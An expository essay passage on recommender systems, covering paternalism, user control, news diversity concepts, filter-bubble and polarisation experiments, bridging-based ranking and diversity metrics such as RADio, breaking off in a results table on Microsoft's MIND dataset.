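Soft paternalism depends on knowing who is ill. In a hypothetical example, 2% of 100,000 users have an eating disorder, and a model detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other users. It flags 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the people it flags don't have the disorder. The disorder is probably more common among people who ask for dieting videos, but even if 10% of them had it, about 36% of the flags would be wrong. Some of the people refused these videos would be following a doctor's advice to lose weight.

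The recommender has gentler options. It can stop recommending dieting videos but leave them available through search. This interferes much less, since hardly anyone has a claim to be shown a particular video they didn't ask for. It can also rank extreme dieting content lower for everyone, which doesn't require guessing about anyone's health. Or it can let the user set a block on a good day and make her wait before she can lift it, which isn't paternalistic because she consents to it.

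None of these fully settles the original case, in which the user has set no block and is asking now. If she is an adult, the best policy is probably to allow ordinary dieting videos on request and offer a route to help without implying a diagnosis, while removing instructions for self-starvation for everyone. Some people would still be better off with a refusal. The case for refusing is stronger when the user is a child, or when she has said that she is ill and wants protection.

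### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists mostly measure autonomy as an experience. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need alongside competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Questionnaires based on it ask people how far they act willingly and how far they feel pressured. In *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, Rafael Calvo and colleagues apply this psychology to a video recommender, using a model called METUX that divides the experience of technology into six spheres. A question for each might be:

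| Sphere | Question about a video app |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did she install it willingly, or because her child's school posts its news there? |
| Interface | Can she find and use the autoplay switch? |
| Task | Can she find the video she came for? |
| Behaviour | Does she watch videos when and as much as she means to? |
| Life | Does the app leave her freer or less free to live as she wants? |
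| Society | Does it affect the choices of people who don't use it? |

Calvo and colleagues argue that an analysis has to cover all six spheres of technology experience, because a product can support autonomy in one and undermine it in another. For example, autoplay saves a user a tap but can lead her to spend the whole evening watching. They also reject the common idea that algorithms are impartial extensions of the user's self, because algorithms also represent the interests of third parties.

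The questionnaires have the same limitation as the authenticity account. The driver would report that he watches trading clips entirely willingly, and his answers would not show how one-sided the clips are.

Perceived control, the belief that one can change the feed, differs from actual control, which is how much the feed changes when one tries. Suppose people ask for fewer trading clips and the share in their feeds falls from 20% to 8%. Some of that drop might have happened anyway as their interest faded. If the company records the same request from a randomly chosen comparison group but delays acting on it, and the share in that group's feeds falls to 17%, acting on the request accounts for 9 of the 12 points.

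The comparison group has in effect received a placebo control, one that looks real but does nothing. Stray and colleagues cite research in which such controls raised users' satisfaction. To separate the feeling of control from actual control, an experiment could give some people no control, some a placebo and some a working one. If average satisfaction came out at 3.2, 3.6 and 3.7, most of the benefit would come from having a control to press, whether or not it worked. A company that looked only at satisfaction would then have little reason to make the control work. Participants would need to agree beforehand that some controls might do nothing, because otherwise the experiment would itself fail to respect their autonomy.

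Most interface studies measure only what people perceive. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) sets out a useful comparison of news recommenders. One version only tells people that it uses their data, another lets them refuse, and a third also lets them adjust the mix of recommendations. But the study measures control by how much influence people think they have.

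In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a clickable mock-up styled after TikTok. Its sliders let them weight different kinds of personal data, favour recent or older behaviour, and mix in random posts. They could also choose how many posts challenged their usual views, from one in fifty to all of them, and save groups of settings as modes for work or relaxation. When asked to keep just one feature, seven people chose the random posts and seven chose the modes.

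Participants generally welcomed the data sliders, though two worried about "feeling objectified" by such fine distinctions. On the services they already used, 12 of the 19 felt they had limited control, even though 14 recognised that likes, blocks or searches could affect what they saw. One said that understanding the algorithm's logic "did not translate into feeling in control". Participants felt more in control when an action had an immediate, visible effect.

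The study compared ratings of control for the mock-up with ratings for the services participants used every day. This comparison favors the mock-up because it never had to rank millions of real posts, so participants had no chance to be disappointed by its rankings. The participants were also mostly students and professionals in technology or design, recruited through one another. The interviews are good evidence of what such people would like to control, but not of how much control the sliders would give them.

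### Telling Facebook what to show

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls for Facebook that let people describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. People can open the controls from the three-dot menu on every post, and Facebook may ask follow-up questions. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Meta uses large language models to interpret the requests and says that recommendations adapt within the same session. The feature began on Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and reached Instagram's Feed and Explore pages in June 2026.

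Users can also edit a list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their behaviour. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. A quick response may well make people feel in control, as Wu and colleagues' participants suggested. It is weaker evidence of actual control a month later because, as Trattner points out, Facebook combines the instructions with its existing signals. If the driver asks for fewer trading clips and then watches two, his request and his behaviour push the ranking in opposite directions, and he has no obvious way to know which will have more effect.

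On the authenticity account, a request that a user has thought about and typed is usually better evidence of what they endorse than a pause over a clip late at night. This supports Trattner's proposal that an explicit request should override later behaviour. Trattner also wants the interface to show how the system has interpreted a request, since topics overlap and a user who asks for less content about trading may still want news about the economy.

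Sunil's report doesn't say how many people use the controls or how much the controls change a feed. Trattner thinks the next step is to test them over time. He would check whether an excluded topic returns early, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what the feed shows instead. Auditors working under EU law could ask the same questions.

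Even controls that passed every test would help only the people who use them. Few of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed had explored the settings on the services they used. Some didn't expect the settings to help, some couldn't find them, and one didn't know they existed. For people like these, the default ranking matters far more than any instructions they could type.

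## What diversity means and why it is wanted

Critics of platforms often ask for more "diversity" in the default ranking, but the word covers several qualities, and improving one can worsen another. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes diversity from novelty, serendipity and coverage, which researchers often measure alongside it.

Diversity, in the technical sense, is how much the items in a list differ from one another. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the example of a search for "orange", which should return the colour, the fruit, the telecoms company, the Dutch royal family and the African river. Novelty is how likely it is that the person has not seen an item before. Serendipity is whether an item pleasantly surprises them. A weather forecast is novel but rarely serendipitous, while an old article can be serendipitous if today's events make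 it relevant again. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least a certain number of users. A music service that gives each listener a single genre could still recommend every song to somebody, so its coverage would be complete even though no listener had a diverse list.

Diversity within a list has three parts, which Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, distinguished in 2007. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. In a list of nine articles, with three each on football, tennis and cycling, swapping one cycling article for one on rowing raises the variety from three topics to four but makes the balance worse (3, 3, 2, 1). Disparity stays low because all four topics are sports. Replacing tennis with taxation and cycling with medicine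 in the original list would raise disparity without changing variety or balance. Anyone who wants a single diversity score has to decide how much weight to give each part.

### Difference with a purpose

Computer scientists usually measure a list's diversity by comparing every pair of items and averaging the differences. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) cites a user study in which such scores could approximate the diversity people perceive well, but only if researchers checked the details in each setting. Even a score that matched perception perfectly would not show whether the differences matter.

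In *Same, Same, but Different* (2018), Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues tried to vary the viewpoints within one topic. They took 386 American news articles about a tax reform and measured how far apart any two were on seven features. Emotional tone got the most weight, because they found that it tended to show whether an article gave reasons for or against something. The writer's apparent confidence got the second most. They counted a satire about the reform's effect on dog owners as a different take from an article about low-income families. But two calm, confident articles that reached opposite conclusions might score as similar, although a citizen deciding whether to support the reform would probably learn more from that pair.

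Normative diversity is variety judged against a social purpose, such as informing citizens. Only differences relevant to that purpose count. For a music service, these might be differences in genre or mood, and the purpose might be to keep listeners from getting bored. For news, the purpose usually comes from a view about what democracy requires of citizens.

### Four news recommenders for the same reader

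*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) draws on theories of democracy to describe three kinds of news recommender: liberal, participatory and deliberative. It also describes a fourth kind, critical, more briefly. Each kind would recommend a different list of news items to the same person.

Suppose a Dutch baker opens a news app. She mostly reads about cycling, and she votes for a party that wants fewer foreign farm workers. That day, parliament is debating a bill to cut their number, a dyke is leaking in the next province, and a big cycling race has just finished.

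| Model | What it serves | What the baker might see first | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Autonomy and self-development | Three pieces on the race, an alert about the dyke and a short report on the bill | Whatever she prefers |
| Participatory | Active citizens and the common good | A clear explainer on the bill, the main parties' positions and how to contact her representative | Engaging and empathetic |
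| Deliberative | Open-minded public debate | The best case against the bill beside the best case for it, with room for comments | Calm and impartial |
| Critical | Voices that usually go unheard | A fruit picker's own account of her housing and her employer | Emotional, even provocative |

In the liberal model, citizens do their democratic duty mainly by voting. Between elections they can read what they like, as long as the media alert them when something needs urgent attention, a role the political scientist John Zaller compared to a "burglar alarm". Narrow reading can even be useful. A reader who follows water management closely, for example, might become the sort of expert a liberal democracy relies on. Helberger calls this an "expertise bubble".

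Helberger counts a feed as a liberal recommender only if it reflects people's free choices, protects their privacy and stays independent of advertisers and parties. She also regards preselected feeds as suspect if people can't see why they got an item or change the settings. Ranking by engagement is therefore not enough to make a feed a liberal recommender, and it would be hard for many commercial feeds to meet these conditions.

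Participatory theorists expect citizens to follow politics. In their view, two readers might get different articles, in language that suits each of them, but the articles should cover the same main topics. The recommender may also nudge a reader who reads only about sport towards some political news.

The deliberative model uses personalisation in an unusual way, to challenge each reader's views, because people form their preferences partly by arguing. To do this, the system has to know or guess what a reader thinks about a topic such as farm workers. A liberal might object that nobody asked it to build up a record of her political opinions. Supporters of the critical model reject the deliberative preference for calm, reasoned speech because they think it favours people who already have power and know how to sound reasonable. Helberger doubts that a critical recommender would develop under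 normal market conditions and suggests that campaign groups or public broadcasters might run one.

She concludes that there is no gold standard, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues add that each media company should choose a model that fits its mission. This works fairly well for newspapers, because a reader can switch to another paper. It works less well for a platform that carries much of a country's political news. If the platform picks the liberal model, the participatory theorist's complaint about uninformed citizens applies to a large part of the electorate.

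*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) criticises research on news recommenders for drawing on too few theories of democracy, mostly liberal and deliberative ones, and for often ignoring agonism. Agonists regard political conflict as permanent, and as healthy so long as opponents accept one another's right to take part. An agonistic recommender might show the baker the most sharply opposed views on the bill without trying to reconcile them.

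### Society's proportions or equal room

The models also differ in how much room they give each view. Jan van Cuilenburg, a Dutch media scholar, contrasted reflection, in which media content mirrors the proportions found in society, with openness, in which all people and ideas get equal attention. Suppose 60% of voters support the bill, 30% want to keep the present rules and 10% want no limit on farm workers. Reflection would give these views 18, 9 and 3 articles in a collection of thirty, and openness would give them 10 each. A collection can satisfy both only if the views are equally popular. Helberger's liberal and participatory recommenders tend towards proportional shares, and her deliberative one towards equal shares.

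Reflection shows people how opinion is divided, so they are less likely to mistake a fringe for a mass movement. It also helps popular views stay popular, because few people adopt a view they rarely encounter. Openness gives new ideas a chance by giving each view equal room, but someone then has to decide what counts as a separate view. If the opponents of any limit split into an economic camp and a humanitarian camp, they could claim twice as much room. Equal room can also mislead people about facts, for instance when a baseless claim about a vaccine gets as many articles as the medical evidence. An editor could treat disagreements about values equally and test factual claims for accuracy, but many political arguments mix the two.

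Because of disputes like this, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest that diversity may be an "essentially contested concept". The term comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it to ideas such as art and democracy. People agree that these are valuable but keep disputing, with good arguments, what they consist of. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found different conceptions of diversity even among staff at three Dutch public media organisations. They worry that searching for one agreed definition would halt progress, or that teams would settle for whatever their data made easy to count.

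A sceptic could reply that the word "diversity" is ambiguous, and that the baker's four lists serve four separate ideals. Either way, a designer has to say which differences the system should produce and why. Compromise is easier on the sceptic's reading, because people who want different things can sometimes each get some of what they want, whereas people who dispute the meaning of one ideal tend to think the others are wrong.

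### The democratic argument

Møller Hartley and Petrucci, whose work Starke, Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Report on NORMalize*, trace the interest in diverse news to two worries, choice overload and filter bubbles. The worry about filter bubbles leads to an argument with three premises:

1. Personalised feeds narrow what people see.
2. This narrowing harms citizens or public debate.
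3. Showing people more varied content repairs the harm.

If all three hold, recommender systems ought to show more varied content.

### Do personalised feeds narrow what people see?

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011. According to *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019), he argued that companies raise engagement and advertising revenue by showing people information that resembles what they already believe. A later review by Lien Michiels and others made the idea testable by defining a filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, resulting from the choices of the people and organisations involved. Under this definition, a feed that has always been equally narrow is not a filter bubble.

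*From Walls to Windows* (Bekavac, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used that definition to test Instagram with a software agent. The agent opened the Explore page, which offered 20 posts at a time, and a language model judged whether each post was about a chosen topic. The agent interacted with matching posts, for example by liking them, and then fetched more. When the topic was aviation or kittens, over 75% of the recommended posts were about it within 150 posts, or roughly an hour of scrolling. Aviation reached 85%. When the topic was the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, most recommendations were about it within 250 posts, or about two hours.

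This shows that Instagram can narrow a feed quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens to people. Bekavac and colleagues acknowledge that the feeds were artificially constructed, and hardly anyone spends an hour responding only to aeroplanes. A liberal would say that Instagram served such an agent well, because its responses amounted to a request for aeroplanes. Comparing it with an agent that scrolled at the same speed without liking anything would show how much of the narrowing came from the agent's own behaviour. The results also concern topics, not viewpoints. The share of posts about Israel and the Palestinians would be the same whether those posts contained every shade of opinion or only one. The language model was also less reliable on this topic, where its agreement with two human labellers was only 0.42 and 0.50 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement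 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Studies of people's browsing seem to conflict, partly because they compare different things. Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, analysed a huge collection of web clicks and found that people reached a significantly narrower range of sources through social media than through search. Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, used about a year of browsing history donated by 179 people in the Netherlands. They found that the same person read a wider range of outlets and topics when arriving through search or social media than when going directly to a news site. Both findings can be true, because social media may lead people to fewer sources than search does but to more than going directly to a news site.

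Damian Trilling, a researcher on the Dutch study, says in the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* that most users don't stick to a few topics or simply accept what an algorithm suggests. He is more concerned about services such as TikTok, where the algorithm responds very closely to what each user does.

On X, personalisation sometimes shows people more posts from the opposing political side. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts that each participant would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological feed. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological feed. For Republicans and independents together, they made up 54.2% in the ranked feed and 52.4% in the chronological feed. Both groups saw mostly their own side's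 posts in both feeds, so much of the one-sidedness came from the accounts they had chosen to follow. The mix of account types changed far more. News outlets supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked feed, where entertainers and political activists supplied a larger share.

*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 empirical studies and concluded that they define and measure filter bubbles so differently that their findings are hard to compare. On present evidence, feeds can narrow sharply for people who respond to only one thing, but there is little support for the claim that personalisation shuts most people off from opposing views.

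### Does a narrower feed do harm?

A narrow feed can be good for some people. A gay teenager in a hostile town, for example, might be much better off with one. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) cites research on "protective" filter bubbles, which people seek out to shield themselves from hate speech, persecution or distressing news. Helberger adds that a marginalised group may need a space of its own before its members find the courage to speak in public.

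The usual fear is that a narrow feed makes people more extreme or more hostile. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters compared with one's own, and researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on it. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one sorted by time for three months. This changed what people saw considerably, for example by showing Facebook users more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested narrowness more directly by cutting what 23,377 Facebook users saw from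 like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured.

These results are strong evidence that widening a feed for a few months does not change minds. They are weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect, because the experiments changed feeds that people had already used for years. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the switch in both directions on X by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their policy priorities and views of current events than those who stayed on it (0.12 SD), while switching the other way had no such effect.

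The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in either feed. If something similar had happened on Facebook before 2020, turning off the ranking would not have undone it. However, people who choose a feed sorted by time may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe, so part of the asymmetry could come from those differences rather than the ranking.

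The experiment on X found that ranking influenced opinion. The ranked feed tilted everyone's selection in one direction, but it gave Democrats a more politically mixed selection than they would have had otherwise, so the harm, if it is one, doesn't look like a filter bubble. The ranked feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation. Someone who checked only whether each user's feed contained several viewpoints could easily miss a tilt like this.

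In all of these experiments, researchers changed what some people saw and then asked them what they thought. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post also learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A politician who learns that insults spread further than proposals will write more insults. As with wellbeing, a test on some of a platform's users would miss this change.

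Some democratic reasons for wanting diversity don't depend on how it affects people's attitudes. Participants in the workshop that Starke and colleagues describe held that some news should reach everyone. If half the baker's town has never heard of the bill, the town can't debate it, even if nobody there has become more extreme. A deliberative theorist could add that voters owe one another a hearing before they impose a law. A citizen who never meets the other side's arguments hasn't given them that hearing, however warmly she feels towards their supporters. This defence of diversity is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that varied feeds will make people more tolerant.

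### Does showing people the other side help?

The evidence that exposure to opposing views reduces hostility is mixed. In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. In a study published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. This made them slightly less polarised, by 0.96 points on the warmth scale. The results may differ partly because Levy's participants were exposed to news outlets, whereas some of the messages Bail's participants saw came from politicians and opinion leaders.

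Making a feed more diverse can also make it more hostile. If the baker's app adds posts from people who call her party's voters racists, she sees more viewpoints but gets a worse impression of the people who hold them. A feed can also become less hostile by showing fewer viewpoints. In the Twitter audit described earlier, the feed people said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side.

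*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment on X that changed how much hostility people saw without setting out to add opposing views. In the summer of 2024, the team recruited American Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgement of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as polarising. They made up about a third of the political posts, or a tenth of everything people saw.

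The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
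| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite effects, so the two halves of the experiment support each other. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might have found a small one.

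The effects on warmth were only just statistically significant. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The team compares the average change, two degrees after a week, to three years of the long-term rise in polarisation, which makes it sound more lasting than the study can show. The effect on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The added posts agreed with the participants' own politics, so hostile talk from their own side made people colder towards the other side. A feed can therefore do harm by showing people how their allies speak about their opponents, and a rule that requires more opposing views would not remove those posts.

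### Ranking by what both sides approve

Bridging-based ranking is meant to avoid the choice between diversity and civility by favouring items that people on different sides approve of. Suppose the farm-worker bill has as many supporters as opponents. Post A mocks the opponents, and 80% of supporters and 5% of opponents approve of it. Post B describes a farm where both sides found something to agree with, and 40% of each side approve of it. Average approval is 42.5% for A and 40% for B, so an ordinary popularity ranking puts A first. A simple bridging score might instead multiply the two approval rates, which gives A 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and puts B first.

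X's Community Notes uses a version of this idea to decide which corrections to display under posts. A note appears when people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested two approaches to bridging on Facebook, Reddit and X. One, "Diverse Approval", replaced posts about politics and social issues with posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The other moved posts up the feed if their text showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One version of it also moved down posts containing insults or moral outrage.

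Stray and colleagues report that all five rankings in the challenge pointed towards less affective polarisation, but only two had a statistically significant effect individually. The ranking that combined constructive qualities with less outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD. Promoting constructive qualities alone did not have a significant effect, and neither did Diverse Approval, which comes closest to the original idea of bridging. The differences between the rankings are too small to show which is best. Still, these results, like those of Piccardi and colleagues, suggest that showing people less hostility matters.

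The other successful ranking did increase diversity. "Add News" inserted articles on subjects that suited each user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, which counts in favour of varied exposure when the material is reliable news. But users reported worse experiences (−0.068 SD). They also did no better on questions about the news, which would especially disappoint a participatory theorist.

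Polarisation fell overall both because people felt warmer towards the other party and because they felt cooler towards their own. Whether the cooling is progress depends on one's theory of democracy. A deliberative democrat may welcome some distance from one's own side, while a participatory democrat might worry that people will lose the party attachment that motivates them to attend meetings and vote.

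These effects are small. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a whole platform ranked this way, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write posts that appeal to both sides, but nobody has measured this yet.

Critical theorists have the strongest reason to object to bridging. The fruit picker's angry account of her housing would probably score badly because many of the bill's supporters would dislike it, and it might deserve attention for that reason. Many demands for equal rights began as views that a majority disliked. Stray and colleagues partly answer this objection. Drawing on agonistic theory, they say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. But a score that rewards approval from both sides penalizes harsh truths as well as insults, whatever its designers intend.

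Bridging also requires dividing people into groups, and whoever chooses the groups decides which agreements count. The American tests had two parties to work with, but the Dutch parliament has more than a dozen, and people who agree about farm workers may disagree about taxes. Opposing groups can also approve of something false, such as a flattering story about their country's past.

A news app could limit these risks by using bridging for only part of its list. The top ten items in the baker's app might include four that people on both sides value, two on the day's main news, one from a voice that rarely gets heard, and three about cycling.

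## How diversity is measured

An editor can read ten headlines and judge whether they cover a farm-worker bill from more than one side. A news app with a million readers may produce millions of different lists a day, so it needs a formula to measure their diversity. The most common formula compares the items in a list with one another. Newer ones compare the list with something outside it, such as everything the newsroom published that day, so the designer has to decide what a good list should resemble.

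### The average difference between items

The usual comparison of items in pairs is called intra-list distance. For a list of n items,

intra-list distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs

where d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, usually from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Suppose the baker's app shows two reports on the cycling race, which are 0.1 apart, and one article in favour of the bill, which is 0.9 from each of them. The score is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63. If a weather forecast that is 0.9 from everything replaces one race report, the score rises to 0.9. If an article against the bill replaces it instead, and uses much the same words as the article in favour, the score stays at 0.63. By this measure the forecast is the better addition, although a deliberative democrat would certainly pick the second article on the bill.

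The formula works for films, books or news because the designer chooses how to measure the distance between items. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, point out that researchers seldom explain this choice and may use whatever data they have. They tested whether some common choices match people's perceptions of diversity. Crowdworkers rated the diversity of lists of seven films or seven recipes on a five-point scale. Of the 791 participants, 531 passed the attention checks and were included in the analysis.

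| Items | Basis for comparing two items | Participants | Did ratings differ significantly between ordinary lists with low and high scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Patterns in users' past ratings | 223 | Yes |
| Recipes | Patterns in users' past ratings | 195 | No |
| Films | Shared genres | 55 | No |
| Recipes | Ingredients and cooking directions | 58 | Yes |

The same method worked for films but not for recipes. Genre did not work for films, even though participants named it most often when asked how they judged a list. This result is the least certain of the four, because the ratings did move in the expected direction (from 4.09 for the most varied list to 3.82 for the least) and 55 people may have been too few to confirm a modest difference.

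People were also less sensitive than the formula to differences in similarity. None of the four studies found a significant difference in ratings between the lists with low and medium similarity. In the first film study, those two lists were rated 4.05 and 4.12, and only the most uniform ordinary list was rated clearly lower, at 3.17. A team could therefore report a large gain in diversity that users would not notice. The formula also ignores the order of the items, but this may matter little in short lists, since reordering the seven items had no detectable effect on the ratings.

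None of the studies used news. Jesse and colleagues cite earlier research that found similarity formulas matched people's judgement much less closely for news than for films or recipes.

### Five metrics for four kinds of democracy

*Recommenders with a mission*, by Vrijenhoek and colleagues, proposes five metrics for measuring diversity against a social purpose, based on what the four models of democracy require of the news. Each metric compares the recommended list with some context. A dash means the model has no particular requirement.

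| Metric | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics in the list and in the reader's history | Close match | Loose match | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of the articles in the list and in the reader's history | Close match | Close match | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in different readers' lists | High | Low | Low | Low |
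| Activation | Strength of emotion in the list and in all available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Viewpoints in the list and in a target mix | – | Target: shares in the supply | Target: equal shares | Target: inverted shares |
| Alternative voices | Mentions of people from minority and majority groups, in the list and in all available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

*Calibration* measures how closely a list fits the reader. The list full of cycling that a liberal recommender would give the baker closely matches her history.

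*Fragmentation* is the only one of the five that compares readers. It is based on news events rather than single articles, so two readers who see different reports on the same debate in parliament still have that debate in common. Vrijenhoek and colleagues favour low fragmentation for the critical model too, because it is meant to draw everyone's attention to imbalances of power, though their summary table leaves that cell empty.

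*Activation* is based on research that links emotion, especially anger, to collective action. Software scores the feeling in a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the metric ignores the sign, so a furious article at −0.8 and a jubilant one at 0.8 count as equally activating. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since anger can also make people withdraw.

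*Representation* concerns what the articles say, and *alternative voices* concerns who says it. An article in which a minister describes the hardships of fruit pickers might add to representation, while a fruit picker's own account would add to both. Representation doesn't require every list to contain every view, as long as all the lists together have the right balance.

The first versions of these metrics used different mathematics and scales, so an editor could hardly compare them. Calibration ran from 0 to infinity, fragmentation from 0 to 1, and activation from −1 to 1. Alternative voices was a ratio in which 1 meant that the list mentioned both groups in the same proportions as the supply. All the metrics except fragmentation also ignored the order of the list, although readers are much more likely to see the first article than the tenth.

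### One formula for all five

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced the five calculations with one. Before running this three-step calculation, a team has to decide which feature of the articles to count, which distribution to compare it with, and whether the difference should be large or small.

First, each position in the list gets a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so the second item counts half as much as the first. Second, the weights give the share of each category x in the list:

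Q(x) = (sum of the weights of items in category x) / (sum of all the weights)

Third, the formula compares Q with P, the shares in the chosen context, by measuring how far each lies from their midpoint, M = (P + Q) / 2:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x) / M(x)) )

The measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Unlike the older Kullback–Leibler divergence, it has the same value whichever distribution comes first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also has no upper limit, and it has no finite value if a list omits a category that the context contains. When the context is itself a ranked list, such as another reader's recommendations, its items are weighted too. In a reading history, the most recent articles count most.

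Suppose that 50% of the party mentions in a day's articles are of party A, 30% of party B and 20% of party C. The app recommends four articles, which mention, in order, A, A, B and A. Their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to about 2.08. Party A has 1.75 of that total, or 84%, party B has 16% and party C has 0%. The divergence from the supply is about 0.38. If the target is equal shares for all three parties, the divergence is about 0.52.

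Both numbers are correct, but the first applies to a participatory recommender, which should reflect prevalent views, and the second to a deliberative recommender. Two other lists show how much this choice matters. The last column uses a critical target, which gives each party a share (about 19%, 32% and 48%) inversely proportional to its share of the supply.

| Parties in order | Weighted shares of A, B and C | Divergence from supply | From equal shares | From inverted shares |
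|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, A | 84%, 16%, 0% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| A, B, C, A | 60%, 24%, 16% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| C, B, A, A | 28%, 24%, 48% | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The second and third lists mention the same parties equally often and differ only in order. The second is much better if the list should mirror the supply, and the third is better if parties should have equal room. Which list is more diverse depends on which of these goals an editor chooses, and mathematics cannot settle that choice.

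The common formula measures how far a list lies from its context but not in which direction. The original activation score was positive for a list more emotional than the supply and negative for a calmer one, whereas the new formula treats both only as divergent. This matters most for the critical model, for which Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommend a high divergence from the supply on representation and alternative voices. By that rule, the list A, A, B, A (0.38) would rank above C, B, A, A (0.26), although the first list leaves out the smallest party. Their earlier definition of representation avoided this problem by inverting the target and aiming for a low divergence from it, as in the last column of the table. A team with critical aims would do better to keep that version.

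The formula also treats all categories as equally different. Replacing a far-left party with a moderate left-wing one changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one. Numerical measures such as emotional strength have to be divided into categories, so two nearly identical articles can end up in different ones.

### Results on Microsoft's news data

Both versions of the study tested the formula on MIND, a public dataset of clicks by a million users of Microsoft's MSN News in October and November 2019. Each record shows which articles a user saw, which ones they clicked and what they had read before. The study compared four neural networks trained to predict clicks with two simple alternatives, one that picked the most clicked articles and one that picked at random. The extended version, *RADio\** (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), also calculated intra-list distance.

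| | Four neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (complexity) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
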